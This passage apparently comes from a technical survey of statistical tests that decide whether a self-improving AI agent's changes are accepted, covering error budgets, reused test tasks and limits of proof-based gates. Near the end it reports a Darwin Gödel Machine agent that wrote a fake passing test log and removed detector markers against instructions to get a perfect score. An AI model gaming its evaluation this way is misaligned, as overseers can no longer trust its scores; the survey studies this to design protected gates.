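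In the noisy runs, the model's answers varied randomly and no large improvement was available. Greedy acceptance adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72–100% of them were worthless or harmful. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. The largest had no net change in accuracy, and none of its adopted changes helped. Over three runs with each of the two smaller models, PACE adopted one change per model, neither of them useful. It adopted none with the largest.

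An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did about as well in both experiments, so these results mostly show that using any proper test helps. The improvements were also very large. To reach a wealth of 20 at λ = 0.5, a candidate must be at least eight tasks ahead of the incumbent, which is 20 percentage points on a set of 40. When ZayxShawn planted a milder instruction that lowered performance by only 18 points, PACE recovered 14 of them on average, and greedy acceptance recovered all 18. ZayxShawn accepts that PACE is unsuitable where real gains are tiny and missing one does more harm than adopting a bad change.

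### Statistical Gödel Machines: a limit on the whole run

PACE allows a 5% chance of error for each candidate, so an agent that tests 100 worthless candidates may adopt up to five of them on average. The Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) of Wu and colleagues uses an error budget δ to limit the chance of even one false acceptance in the whole run. If it makes the same kind of bet and gives the k-th test the level δ/(k(k+1)), the wealth must reach k(k+1)/δ. For δ = 0.05, the requirements are:

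| Test | Wealth required | Straight wins needed at λ = 0.5 | Tasks typically needed at λ = 0.2 if the candidate wins 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE, every test | 20 | 8 | 150 |
| SGM, 1st test | 40 | 10 | 180 |
| SGM, 10th test | 2,200 | 19 | 380 |
| SGM, 100th test | 202,000 | 31 | 610 |

Because wealth compounds, a ten-thousandfold increase in the required wealth only quadruples the number of tasks needed. A gate that can't get more tasks loses power. Wu and colleagues calculated that, with at most 512 tasks per test and λ = 0.2, a candidate that wins 55% of the tasks passes 28.7% of the time at the 5% level, but only 4.6% of the time if it is the tenth candidate. Even the best valid test at the tenth candidate's level would pass it no more than 14.6% of the time.

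In Wu and colleagues' simulation of an agent tuning an integration routine, 76.5% of greedy runs had a false acceptance, and all of those runs adopted a change that made the routine strictly worse. SGM had no such runs. The greedy runs still produced routines nearly as good as SGM's, solving 75.8% of the tasks compared with 77.7%. SGM needed 8.9 times as many evaluations, 2,848 per run compared with 320.

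Two other results from this simulation weaken the case for an error limit on the whole run. Testing each candidate separately at 5% prevented false acceptances as well as SGM did, used slightly fewer evaluations, and ended with the same success rate. When Wu and colleagues required more precise answers from the routine, the greedy rule made no false acceptances either. All the rules that allowed changes then reached the same final result, but SGM used three times as many evaluations as the greedy rule.

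In their ImageNet-100 experiment with an image classifier, the gate accepted one update and rejected the next. In each round, they trained three copies of the current classifier at different learning rates (how strongly each batch of images changes the weights) and submitted the best copy to the gate. The gate used one exact test on 25,000 draws instead of a series of bets.

In the first round, only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws and only the incumbent on 954. In the second, the counts were 401 and 405. On 12,804 pictures reserved for a final check, the first change raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, and the rejected candidate would have added 0.04 points, so both decisions look right. But greedy acceptance would have ended with almost the same accuracy, and two decisions can't show how often the gate makes mistakes.

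### TRUST: a limit on the share of bad changes

Gao and colleagues think that limiting the chance of even one false acceptance in a run makes a gate too cautious. Their gate, TRUST, instead limits the expected share of accepted changes that are bad, to 30% in their main experiments.

TRUST also divides a budget among its tests, but each acceptance makes later tests easier to pass. In a run of 30 rounds with a budget of 0.30, the first test normally gets a level of 0.01, so the wealth must reach 100. After four acceptances, the level is normally 0.05, and a wealth of 20 is enough. The level rises because one bad change makes up a smaller share of five accepted changes than of one. A language model may raise or lower the level for a candidate after reading about it, but only before the test. A poor choice of level can therefore reduce the test's power but can't break the guarantee.

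Under the guarantee, a change is bad only if it lowers the true score by at least 10 percentage points, which makes acceptance much easier. If a candidate scores exactly the same as the incumbent on all 40 tasks, that is evidence that it is not 10 points worse. This result would raise the wealth to about 9, before the correction for reused tasks described below.

Gao and colleagues compared the gates on three benchmarks, two of reading questions and one of programming problems. They used two language models, which gives six settings, and ran each gate five times in each setting. A run had 30 rounds, and each test used up to 40 tasks from a pool of 200. They checked the results on 300 other tasks, and there they counted every accepted change that brought no improvement, not only losses of 10 points. The table averages the six settings:

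| Gate | What it limits | Final gain (points) | Accepted changes that brought no improvement | Largest drop during a run (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Nothing | 23.6 | 45.59% | 4.96 |
| PACE | Chance of error per decision | 22.4 | 1.1% | 0.01 |
| SGM, Hoeffding test | Chance of any error in the run | 2.8 | 0% | 0 |
| SGM, Bernstein test | Chance of any error in the run | 0 | 0% | 0 |
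| TRUST | Expected share of bad changes | 24.8 | 2.78% | 0.05 |

The two versions of SGM accepted three changes in total across all their runs. The number of tasks largely explains this. Wu and colleagues' Hoeffding test accepts a candidate only if its average gain on n tasks exceeds √(2 ln(1/α)/n). With 40 tasks and the values of α that Gao and colleagues chose, a candidate must gain more than 32 points to pass the first test and more than 47 to pass the tenth. With the 25,000 draws of the ImageNet-100 run, a gain of about 1.3 points would pass the first test. Forty tasks per test are therefore far too few for these two tests, but a limit on the whole run may still be useful where many more tasks are available.

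TRUST's higher power also depends heavily on the tolerated loss, which Gao and colleagues varied in one setting. With no tolerance, TRUST accepted no changes either. A tolerance of 5 points led to a final gain of 4.9 points, and a tolerance of 10 points led to a gain of 11.6. At 15 points the gain was still 11.6, but 58% of the accepted changes brought no improvement.

Tolerated losses can accumulate over successive updates, as they do with medical software. *TAME* (2026), which proposes a model of acceptance in self-improvement loops, points out that TRUST's lower bound on the final gain subtracts up to the full tolerance for every accepted update. With a tolerance of 10 points, a few updates may leave very little of that bound. In the experiments, TRUST did much better than its guarantee requires. One reason may be that Gao and colleagues planted obvious faults in the starting harness,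 such as an instruction to answer every question with the first title shown. Repairing such faults brings gains large enough for a small sample to detect.

It is less clear that careful gates produce better agents. TRUST's average gain was only 1.2 points higher than greedy acceptance's, and greedy acceptance did better in two of the six settings. *TAME* reports that the statistical gates Hu and Tang tested had no advantage in final score over whole runs, but that another system, SAGE, beat greedy acceptance in all 20 of its settings. The greedy rule makes many mistakes, but it adopts many small improvements that stricter gates miss. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it accepted about half of the candidates that were really better, while TRUST accepted 14% and PACE 8%. Statistical gates are therefore most useful where a bad change does lasting damage or where people need the agent to behave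 predictably between updates.

### Fresh tasks and reused tasks

All three guarantees depend on assumptions about the test tasks. The betting argument requires that a candidate with no real advantage be no more likely to win the next task than to lose it, given everything that has happened so far. Testing a frozen candidate on fresh tasks meets this requirement, but reusing tasks may violate it because the proposer may have tailored the candidate to them, as with the Lady Gaga question.

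ZayxShawn reuses the same 40 tasks for the whole run and studies the effect of this reuse through experiments, because its theorem doesn't cover it. The results are reassuring but limited, since the separate model that proposed the edits had little opportunity to store answers, unlike an agent that can edit its own memory.

Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by narrowing the claim. In the ImageNet-100 run, both tests used the same pool of pictures, but each used new random draws made after the candidate was fixed. The guarantee then covers accuracy on the pool, even if the candidate has memorized some of its pictures. It doesn't cover new pictures, so the final check on other pictures was necessary.

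TRUST includes a correction for reuse, called β. It assumes that familiarity with a task raises a bad candidate's expected score by no more than a fixed amount, and requires correspondingly more evidence from tasks the gate has used before. The main experiments set β at 0.01, which allows for 2 percentage points of inflation. Nobody has measured whether that is enough, and Gao and colleagues say they have no way to determine the right value from data. After ten rounds of 40 tasks, the gate has used about 89% of the pool of 200, so nearly all the later evidence depends on this assumption.

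The experiments that varied the tolerance also show how much β matters. With no correction, 23% of the accepted changes brought no improvement. That share fell to 10% at β = 0.01 and to zero at β = 0.03, but the final gain fell from 11.6 to 7.1 points. In the stress test with 20 questions, the gap between the familiar and unfamiliar questions grew to 26.6 points in ten rounds. That test was much harsher than the main experiments, but it shows that an allowance of 2 points can't be safe for every agent.

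Another approach is to limit what the proposer learns. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) describes a method called REUSE, in which the proposer learns only whether the gate accepted each candidate, and the test corrects for every possible history of decisions. In a simple version of the argument, the proposer has seen nine yes-or-no answers before the tenth test, so there are at most 2⁹ = 512 possible histories. If everything else about the proposer is fixed in advance, each history leads to one candidate. A test strict enough to cover all 512 candidates at once is therefore valid for the one that appears. The required wealth rises from 20 to 10,240, so at λ = 0.2 a candidate that wins 60% of the tasks needs about 460 tasks instead of 150.

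This is practical, but the proposer no longer sees which tasks failed, which is often the most useful information for writing the next edit. An agent could keep one set of tasks for learning and another for the gate. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) uses a similar counting argument to calculate how many test tasks a coding agent needs if it will accept at most K updates.

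*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that heavily reused machine learning benchmarks have often stayed useful for longer than worst-case theory predicts. But in its stress tests, agents that could see results on individual test examples and were told to maximise the score aggressively found strategies that failed without access to the test set. A self-improving agent may be closer to these agents than to a human researcher who occasionally submits to a leaderboard.

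### Paying for each score only once

Evaluations are the main use of resources in all these gates. Agents often propose several candidates at once, and a gate that tests them one at a time may rerun the incumbent for every comparison. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate called BranchCert that avoids these reruns.

In the main experiment, a language model proposed eight new versions of its own system prompt in each round. The gate had 1,500 maths problems and 1,500 general knowledge questions. A candidate qualified if it gained at least 2 points on the maths problems and lost no more than 2 on the general knowledge questions. Scoring the current prompt and all eight candidates on every question would take 9 × 3,000 = 27,000 evaluations per round.

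BranchCert runs every version on the tasks in the same random order, so it computes each of the incumbent's scores once and uses it in all eight comparisons. Because the set of tasks is finite, each result also leaves fewer unknown. If a candidate is 100 problems behind with 50 left, no further test is necessary. Betting settles most comparisons long before that point.

The gate also uses scores from earlier rounds to predict each new result. If nearly every earlier version solved a problem, the candidate will probably solve it too, so its success provides little new information. BranchCert bets only on the difference between the result and the prediction. It fixes all the predictions before drawing the random order, so their total is known and it can correct for them exactly. Bad predictions slow the test but don't affect its validity. In one check, predictions with exactly the wrong sign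 increased the number of evaluations by 5.8%, while perfect predictions reduced it by 45.2%.

Over six series of eight rounds, BranchCert needed 19.4% of the full set of evaluations. It needed 23.2% without the earlier scores, and the method without betting needed 39.9%. Wang and colleagues replayed these rounds 384 times in different random orders, and BranchCert never reached a wrong verdict. In 41 of the 48 rounds, the correct verdict was that no candidate qualified. A gate that compares versions on three maths problems and three control questions, modelled on the one in the prompt optimiser GEPA, accepted a candidate that didn't qualify in 57.8% of the replays.

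Saving evaluations can also make the agent better, because the loop can run more rounds on the same budget. With enough evaluations for four rounds of full scoring, a loop with BranchCert ran twelve. Over three runs of each, accuracy on separate maths problems averaged 86.5% with full scoring and 92.4% with BranchCert. The difference is barely larger than its margin of error, so it needs confirmation. BranchCert reduces computing by less than it reduces evaluations, because graphics processors run tasks in batches and finish some that the gate turns out not to need. In a live test of one round, versions of BranchCert generated 48–62% as much text as full scoring would have.

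The guarantee depends on the random order. When Wang and colleagues used a fixed order on a public benchmark, 20.8% of the verdicts were wrong. The guarantee also covers only the scores on the 3,000 tasks, just as Wu and colleagues' guarantee covers only a pool of pictures. In this case, the gains did carry over to 500 new maths problems, where the final prompts scored 4.9 points higher on average than the original ones.

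### A gate that the agent cannot edit

None of these guarantees would hold if the agent could rewrite the gate. An agent with access to the record of past tests could reset the count, so that its hundredth candidate needed a wealth of 40 instead of 202,000. A change that restarted the program and lost the record would have the same effect, even if the agent intended no harm.

The protected layer in Wu and colleagues' design keeps the gate out of the agent's reach. The gate assigns a level to each test and saves it permanently before revealing any results. A test that fails or is interrupted still uses its share of the budget. Before installing an accepted candidate, the system checks that it is exactly the version that passed.

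The limits on what the agent may change are therefore part of the guarantee. Anyone who improves the evaluator or changes the goal needs a separate argument that the new gate is valid, and the old certificates don't carry over. The original Gödel machine doesn't have this restriction and may rewrite every part of itself. The restriction is reasonable for today's agents, since most of what people want to improve in them lies outside the gate.

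Sengupta's system, SEA, has a protected gate but still leaves much unproved. SEA keeps the language model frozen and lets the agent change the harness and a small component that chooses among strategy instructions. Several controllers use betting tests or related methods to decide on updates, guard against forgetting, and detect drift in the agent's reward model. Each method has a published guarantee, but Sengupta does not prove that the guarantees still hold when the methods run together in a loop that generates its own data.

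An edit to an agent's harness can change the data that the agent later learns from, so the gate that accepts or rejects edits subtracts an allowance for this shift from the measured gain. The size of the allowance depends on a constant that describes how sensitive the data are to changes in the agent. Sengupta sets this constant by hand, and there is no way to estimate it during a run and guarantee the estimate. If the true value is higher than the chosen one, the gate may accept edits that it should reject.

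There is also little practical evidence about this gate. Sengupta switched it off in the main experiments because a round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for everything else. When it ran alone, it accepted no edits.

That run also shows how noisy the scores are. On 52 software repair tasks, the agent with this gate solved 36, while a control run with every self-improvement method switched off solved 29. The gate had accepted nothing, so the two runs used effectively the same agent and the seven-task difference was due to chance. The full system solved 34 tasks, and Sengupta attributes its five-task advantage over the control to the self-improvement methods. Each was run only once, so this advantage could easily be due to chance as well.

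## Whether statistical tests can hold over an unlimited series of changes

An error budget makes each test stricter than the one before, so if the system never stops proposing changes, the gate could end up rejecting almost every good one. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that this must happen to any gate that classifies changes as safe or unsafe from imperfect evidence, and that a gate based on proof avoids it. Scrivens assumes that the evidence behind each decision never gets better. A gate that can run more tests on later candidates also avoids the problem, and the extra testing per candidate is modest.

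### Two conditions that conflict

Scrivens uses two rates for the n-th candidate. If the candidate is unsafe, the gate accepts it with probability δₙ. If it is safe, the gate accepts it with probability TPRₙ, the true positive rate, which is the gate's power. Safe self-improvement then requires both of these:

δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite

TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … is infinite

The first sum is the expected number of false acceptances if every candidate is unsafe. If the second sum is finite, the system will almost certainly stop accepting changes eventually. A system can easily meet the first condition alone by rejecting every change, or the second alone by accepting every change.

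The two rates are linked because safe and unsafe changes can look alike. Suppose the gate takes one measurement of each candidate, and no result is more than 20 times as likely for a safe candidate as for an unsafe one. Then TPR is at most 20δ, whichever results the gate accepts. If the δs add up to a finite total, so do the TPRs.

Usually this likelihood ratio has no upper limit, because a few extreme results are very strong evidence. But such results are rare, and a standard inequality named after Hölder uses this to give a weaker bound. Let R be the likelihood ratio of a result. TPR is the average of R over unsafe candidates, counting only the results that the gate accepts. For any α above 1, Hölder's inequality gives

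TPR ≤ (average of R^α over unsafe candidates)^(1/α) × δ^(1 − 1/α)

The first factor does not depend on the gate. Calling it C, and writing β for 1 − 1/α, gives Scrivens's bound:

TPR ≤ C × δ^β

For example, suppose the measurements of safe and unsafe candidates follow two bell curves whose means are one standard deviation apart. With α = 3, C is about 2.72 and β is 2/3. By the bound, a gate with δ = 0.001 can then accept at most 2.7% of safe candidates. The best possible gate with that δ accepts 1.8%.

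If δₙ falls as 1/n², the bound in this example falls as 1/n^(4/3), which has a finite sum. Scrivens proves that the sum is also finite for every schedule that falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p > 1, provided the likelihood ratios are not too extreme. The error budget δ/(k(k+1)) meets this condition on the schedule. With a total error budget of 0.05 and means one standard deviation apart, even the best gate would accept only about 0.6 changes on average over an endless series of safe candidates.

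The impossibility result does not cover schedules that fall more slowly, such as 1/(n ln² n). These δs still have a finite sum, but the bounds raise them to a power below 1, which makes the sum of the bounds infinite. With two bell curves, both conditions can hold, because the best gate's ratio of TPR to δ grows fast enough as δ falls to make the sum of the TPRs infinite. The ratio is 18 at δ = 0.001 and 87 at δ = 0.000001. Scrivens acknowledges this exception but considers the faster schedules the practically relevant ones. Since a designer can choose a slower schedule, the calculation for a finite series is the more important result.

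### One million changes

Suppose N candidates share a total risk B. A gate accepts the most safe changes if every test has δ = B/N, and the expected number of acceptances when all N candidates are safe is

U = N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

Φ is the normal distribution function, and the separation Δ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. For a million changes, a total risk of 1 and a separation of 1, Φ⁻¹(0.000001) is −4.75 and Φ(−3.75) is about 0.000087, so the gate accepts about 87 of a million safe changes. With a total risk of 0.05, it accepts about eight. Scrivens compares the 87 with 500,000 for a proof-based gate, assuming the proof succeeds for half of the candidates.

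The separation has a huge effect on this result, and a gate can often increase it. Averaging n independent measurements of the same candidate divides the standard deviation by √n, so it multiplies the separation by √n:

| Measurements per candidate | Separation | Safe changes accepted out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 87 |
| 4 | 2 | 2,950 |
| 9 | 3 | 39,800 |
| 16 | 4 | 226,000 |
| 25 | 5 | 597,000 |

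With 25 times as much evidence, the gate accepts almost 7,000 times as many changes, which is more than the proof-based gate accepts in Scrivens's comparison. The evidence needed per candidate grows slowly with the length of the series. To accept half of all safe candidates at a total risk of 1, the gate needs about 23 measurements per candidate for a million changes and 36 for a billion.

Scrivens correctly argues that a gate cannot escape the limit by adapting to earlier results, because adapting only moves it along a fixed trade-off between the two rates. However, extra measurements change the trade-off.

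The Statistical Gödel Machine shows the same pattern. Wu and colleagues calculate how many paired comparisons are enough for a simple version of their test to accept a real improvement:

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/b))²

Here μ is the true gain on a scale from 0 to 1, αₖ is the significance level of the k-th test, and b is the tolerated chance of missing the improvement. For a gain of 2 percentage points, 90% power and a total error budget of 0.05, the first test needs about 59,000 pairs. The millionth test, at a level of 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, needs about 249,000, because the required sample grows with the logarithm of 1/αₖ. At the speed of Wu and colleagues' image classifier comparison, 249,000 pairs would take about five minutes.

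All million tests together would need about 240 billion pairs, compared with 59 billion if every test needed only as many as the first. The growing samples raise the total only about fourfold, so it is large mainly because there are a million tests. The power stays at 90% throughout, so a gate whose samples grow in this way meets both of Scrivens's conditions, even on a fast schedule.

### When there is no more evidence

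The classifiers in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) judge a candidate from its weights or from summaries such as their average size, so reading the same weights again adds no evidence. Scrivens measured separations of only 0.06 to 0.09 on three simulated robots. Running the candidate does produce new evidence each time, but at a separation of 0.06 per run, a gate would need about 6,300 independent runs to reach a combined separation of 4.75.

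Averaging removes only independent noise, so errors shared by all the measurements set another limit. Suppose a single measurement has a separation of 1, and a flaw in the simulator affects every run of a candidate equally and accounts for a tenth of the variance. However many runs the gate averages, the separation stays below 3.2, and the gate accepts at most about 56,000 of a million safe changes. In medicine the limit may be time or the number of patients, as with the cancer test whose correct answers are known only after 30 months.

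Wu and colleagues also prove that acceptances must eventually stop under a certain condition. Suppose the evidence in any one test is never more than C times as likely under the actual candidate as under a worthless one. As in the example with the ratio of 20, the k-th test then accepts with probability at most C × αₖ. The expected number of acceptances over the whole series is at most C × δ, where δ is the total budget, so there are almost certainly only finitely many.

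A fixed cap on the number of tasks can have this effect. Suppose each test uses at most 40 tasks, each of which the candidate either wins or loses. A worthless candidate wins all 40 about once in 1.1 trillion tests. With a budget of 0.05, the allowed chance of error falls below this after about 234,000 tests, and from then on even a perfect record is not enough to pass. The limit may never matter in practice for larger samples. With 512 tasks per test, C × δ is about 10¹⁵².

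Wu and colleagues stress that this does not force every system with a lifetime guarantee to stop improving. Allowing larger samples can remove the limit on C. Starting a new error budget would also let the system keep accepting changes, but it would give up the original guarantee for the whole series.

### Gains that get smaller

The figure of 249,000 pairs assumes that the millionth candidate still brings a gain of 2 points. A score that cannot exceed 100% can't keep rising by 2 points. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* states the limit: if every accepted edit lowers the true error by at least τ, the number of accepted edits is at most

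(starting error − lowest achievable error) / τ

An agent that starts with an error of 30% and can at best reach 5% can make at most 12 improvements of 2 points each, whatever gate it uses, including one based on proof. In an endless series of improvements on such a score, the gains must get ever smaller, and the number of pairs needed to detect a gain of μ grows as 1/μ². A gain of 0.2 points takes 100 times as many pairs as a gain of 2 points. Scrivens's second condition avoids this problem only because it counts safe changes, whether or not they improve anything.

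Cai and colleagues examine the problem for agents that edit their own harness. One of their acceptance rules requires a large enough gain on tasks that the agent used to fail, and a small enough average change on tasks that it used to solve. The rule counts the full allowed change as a possible loss, which creates a performance ceiling. Suppose an agent solves 96% of its tasks and the rule allows an average change of 5 points on those. The possible loss is 0.96 × 5 = 4.8 points, but fixing every failure would gain only 4, so the rule has to reject every candidate. Another rule, which estimates the candidate's actual losses, can accept improvements above this ceiling.

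Smaller gains still take more runs to measure. Let u be the gap between the agent's average score and a perfect score, and Z the share of tasks it fails. Z can be larger than u because a failed task may earn partial credit. Cai and colleagues construct a hard case in which any reliable test needs, on average, at least Z/(10u) runs of a candidate that is in fact slightly worse. Halving u doubles this minimum if Z stays the same. The minimum is low, at ten runs for Z = 10% and u = 0.1 percentage points, but their own rule may need far more. The number of tasks and the number of runs per task that suffice for their rule both grow roughly as 1/u², so halving u multiplies the total number of runs by about 16.

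Their experiment with data science programming problems shows that too little evidence can stall an agent long before it reaches any ceiling. The agent generated 288 modifications, and about a third appeared to meet the target on separate tasks. The gate, which had only 48 validation tasks for each of four settings, accepted two. It rejected one modification whose estimated contribution on failed tasks was 14.6 points, because the lower confidence limit was 3.8, below the target of 5. Repeated runs on the separate tasks later showed, with 95% confidence, that this modification raised the overall score there by at least 5.6 points.

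### Using one validation set for every change

If fresh data for every test are too expensive, a gate can sometimes reuse one validation set for any number of edits. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* gives a rule for this. Before looking at the data, the designer fixes a family of allowed models and limits its capacity. Capacity here is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that members of the family can label in every possible way. If it is at most K, and the validation set has n examples, the measured error of every model in the family is, with high probability, within roughly

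ε = √((K + ln(1/δ))/n)

of its true error. The gate accepts an edit only if the new model belongs to the family and its measured error is lower by at least 2ε + τ. Since the bound covers the whole family at once, the gate doesn't need to divide an error budget among the tests.

The drawback is that ε is large for large models. Even ignoring constants in the formula, a capacity of 1,000 and a million validation examples give an ε of about 3 points, so an edit must gain more than 6 points. With a capacity of 150,000, getting ε down to 1 point would take about 1.5 billion examples, which rules the method out for most neural networks.

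The same paper proves that a learning guarantee that holds for every possible distribution of data survives self-modification only if the family of all models the agent can reach has finite capacity. For example, an agent might separate two classes with a polynomial and raise its degree whenever this improves the fit. With no cap on the degree, the agent can eventually fit any set of labels, so a good fit is no longer evidence about how it will perform on new examples.

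This is a worst-case result, and large neural networks often do well on new data even when their capacity is far too high for such bounds to be useful. The result also concerns learning from a limited sample, so a gate can still validly test a frozen candidate of any capacity on fresh examples.

### A ball of weights proved safe

Scrivens's proof-based gate accepts only changes that are too small to do harm. Suppose the incumbent controls a robot that never comes closer than a distance m to an obstacle. Suppose also that moving the weights by a distance d shifts the robot's path by at most L × d. L is called a Lipschitz constant. Every version whose weights lie within

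r = m / L

of the incumbent's then avoids the obstacles. These versions form a ball around the incumbent, and the gate only has to measure how far the candidate's weights have moved.

This gate classifies candidates by their distance from the incumbent, accepting every distance below r. It has δ = 0 and still accepts some changes. Scrivens's theorem that no classifier can do this assumes that any result a safe candidate can produce might also come from an unsafe one. The theorem doesn't apply here because no unsafe candidate is closer than r to the incumbent. It applies only when the evidence for safe and unsafe candidates overlaps, and a proof is one way to find evidence that doesn't.

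The companion experiments tested both kinds of gate on a network with 240 parameters that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. All 18 classifiers failed the two conditions, including one with 100% accuracy on its training data. Most had a fixed threshold, and none could gather more evidence for later decisions. A fixed threshold keeps the error rate above zero, so the sum of the δs had to grow without limit.

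The ball gate accepted all 500 changes in its main test, and all were safe, so a gate that accepted everything would have done equally well. The changes were also about 30 times smaller than those given to the classifiers. When Scrivens tested the ball gate on changes of the larger size, it accepted none.

The system can still go beyond one ball by moving to the best version it has found inside it, then measuring a new margin, estimating a new constant and drawing a new ball. Repeating this for ten balls improved the robot's performance by about 10%, but in the run that Scrivens reports in detail, the margin shrank from 0.357 to 0.050. On a simulated arm with obstacles, the radius fell from 0.084 to 0.005, and the reward stopped rising from the sixth ball on. In one of five runs with the arm, the system also accepted six unsafe versions in 400 checks. This is impossible if the margin and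 the constant are right, so at least one of the estimates was wrong.

For robot controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens also derived L mathematically, so the guarantee doesn't depend on an estimate. But the ball is very small, with a radius of 0.009 for 84 parameters and 0.00003 for 17,408. The guarantee is that the robot avoids the obstacles on a fixed list of 50 simulated trips. It does not cover other starting points or a physical robot.

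### The ball gate on language models

Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added parameters, in this case 147,456. The model counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice its value after fine-tuning. This criterion measures the quality of the model's predictions and not whether its answers are harmful.

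All 50 versions tested inside the ball met this standard, and the gate's estimated power was 35%. The zero error rate depends on a Lipschitz constant that Scrivens estimated from 100 random directions and multiplied by five as a safety margin. Without that constant, the 50 passing tests show only, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 6% of versions inside the ball are unsafe.

The estimated constant of 0.168 is also open to doubt. Dividing the margin of 16.31 by it gives a radius of 97, but Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53. Of 100 versions outside this smaller ball, eight were unsafe. If any of those eight lay within a distance of 97, the estimate was too low.

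In the largest experiment, Scrivens fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, for 200 steps. The safety check consisted of ten adversarial prompts. The ball gate accepted 158 steps without running the check, and the model passed all 42 checks at the remaining steps. When Scrivens repeated the experiment with 50 prompts, the gate accepted 151 steps without running the check, and the model failed 20 of the 49 checks at the remaining steps. The final model did not count as safe.

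The similar acceptance rates suggest that the ball's size had little to do with safety. Scrivens takes them as evidence that the method works with any safety check, but they support that conclusion less well. A tiny change in the weights can turn a refusal into a harmful answer, so a pass-or-fail score on fixed prompts can jump and may have no Lipschitz constant. A score that changes smoothly, such as the probability of a refusal, would suit the method better.

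Scrivens has derived a formula for the constant in language models, but the resulting balls are only large enough for about 3.5 training steps in GPT-2 and 2.3 in a model the size of Qwen2.5-7B. The system must then show that a new centre is safe, which for a language model again means testing it on prompts. A valid ball would save computation by extending the test's result to nearby weights, but it can't make the test more reliable.

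## Candidates that exploit or recognise the test

A statistical gate compares scores, so its guarantee is useful only if the score measures what people want and the candidate later behaves as it did during the test. The first condition failed in experiments with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the Gödel machine's proof with benchmark results. Their system starts with one simple agent, a frozen language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an earlier agent as a parent. Another language model reads the logs of the parent's failures and suggests one improvement. The parent makes this change to its own code, and the resulting agent takes the benchmark.

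The new agent doesn't have to beat its parent. It joins an archive as long as it runs and can still edit code, which about half of the new agents could do. Scores matter when the system picks the next parent. An agent that solves a share a of its tasks and already has n working children gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

and its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to this weight. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves 20%. Once the better agent has nine children, the two weights are almost equal.

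Weak agents therefore keep some chance of having descendants, and this seems to have helped. On SWE-bench, a set of real software repair tasks, the best score rose from 20% to 50%. Two of the best agent's ancestors did worse than their own parents. A version of the system that always modified its latest working agent reached only 23%, and one that always picked the highest scorer reached 39.7%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rates an agent by how well its descendants do.

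Most of the gain was probably real. When Zhang and colleagues ran the best SWE-bench agent with a newer language model, it solved 59.5% of 200 tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent. On the full set of a second benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7% of tasks and the original agent solved 14.2%. The best agent had a higher score, 38.0%, on the 50 tasks that had guided the search, a difference one would expect from reusing test tasks.

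### A perfect score from a disabled detector

Language models sometimes write text that looks like a command and its output without running anything. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Sakana AI, which built the system with a university laboratory, describes an agent that wrote a fake log in which its code passed every test. The agent later relied on this log as if the tests had been run.

Zhang and colleagues tried to get the system to fix its own tendency to imitate tool calls. Their harness added special markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call, and the agent lost points. One agent reached 1.67 out of 2 through real improvements. Another reached 2 after only two modifications, but it had removed the code that wrote the markers, against explicit instructions. This disabled the detection without fixing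 the underlying problem.

A significance test would not have caught this, because the candidate's expected score was higher than the incumbent's. Zhang and colleagues used only three tasks per agent, but thousands of fresh tasks would have strengthened the case for accepting the candidate. It would win every task on which the detector caught the incumbent, and eight such wins in a row are enough for PACE to accept it. That acceptance would not count as an error under the error budget. A proof that the measured score would rise would have had the same flaw.

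Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more common when the agent could see the detector's code while modifying itself. In this case the agent could not see that code, but it could edit the code that produced the detector's input. The protected layer that Wu and colleagues propose must therefore cover everything between the agent's behaviour and the score, including the logs. This is a requirement on ordinary software, so engineers can enforce it and perhaps prove that it holds.

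People noticed the removed markers because the archive records every code change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents also cannot change the archive or the rule for picking parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points out that some later systems let the agent edit the modification procedure itself. This gives the agent more ways to interfere with its own evaluation.

### A candidate that is good only if rejected

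*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can be both sound (accepting only real improvements) and complete (accepting every real improvement). This applies even to a gate designed to judge the true goal directly, with no faulty detector in between.

In their simplest example, a program's true score is 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1, and otherwise 0. The incumbent scores 0. The candidate does the following:

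1. It runs the gate on the incumbent and on itself.
2. If the gate accepts, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, it outputs 1.

If the gate accepts this candidate, the candidate scores 0, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects it, the candidate scores 1, so the gate is not complete. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. Like Löb's theorem, the argument uses self-reference, but it applies to every gate that a computer can run, including gates that don't use proofs.

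Adding randomness to the gate does not help. Suppose a gate flips coins and decides correctly with probability at least 2/3 for every candidate. A computer could run through every sequence of coin flips, calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts, and accept whenever this is at least one half. This would be a sound and complete deterministic gate, which cannot exist. Keeping the gate secret makes the candidate it misjudges harder to write, but that candidate still exists, and a proposer can learn about the gate from its decisions.

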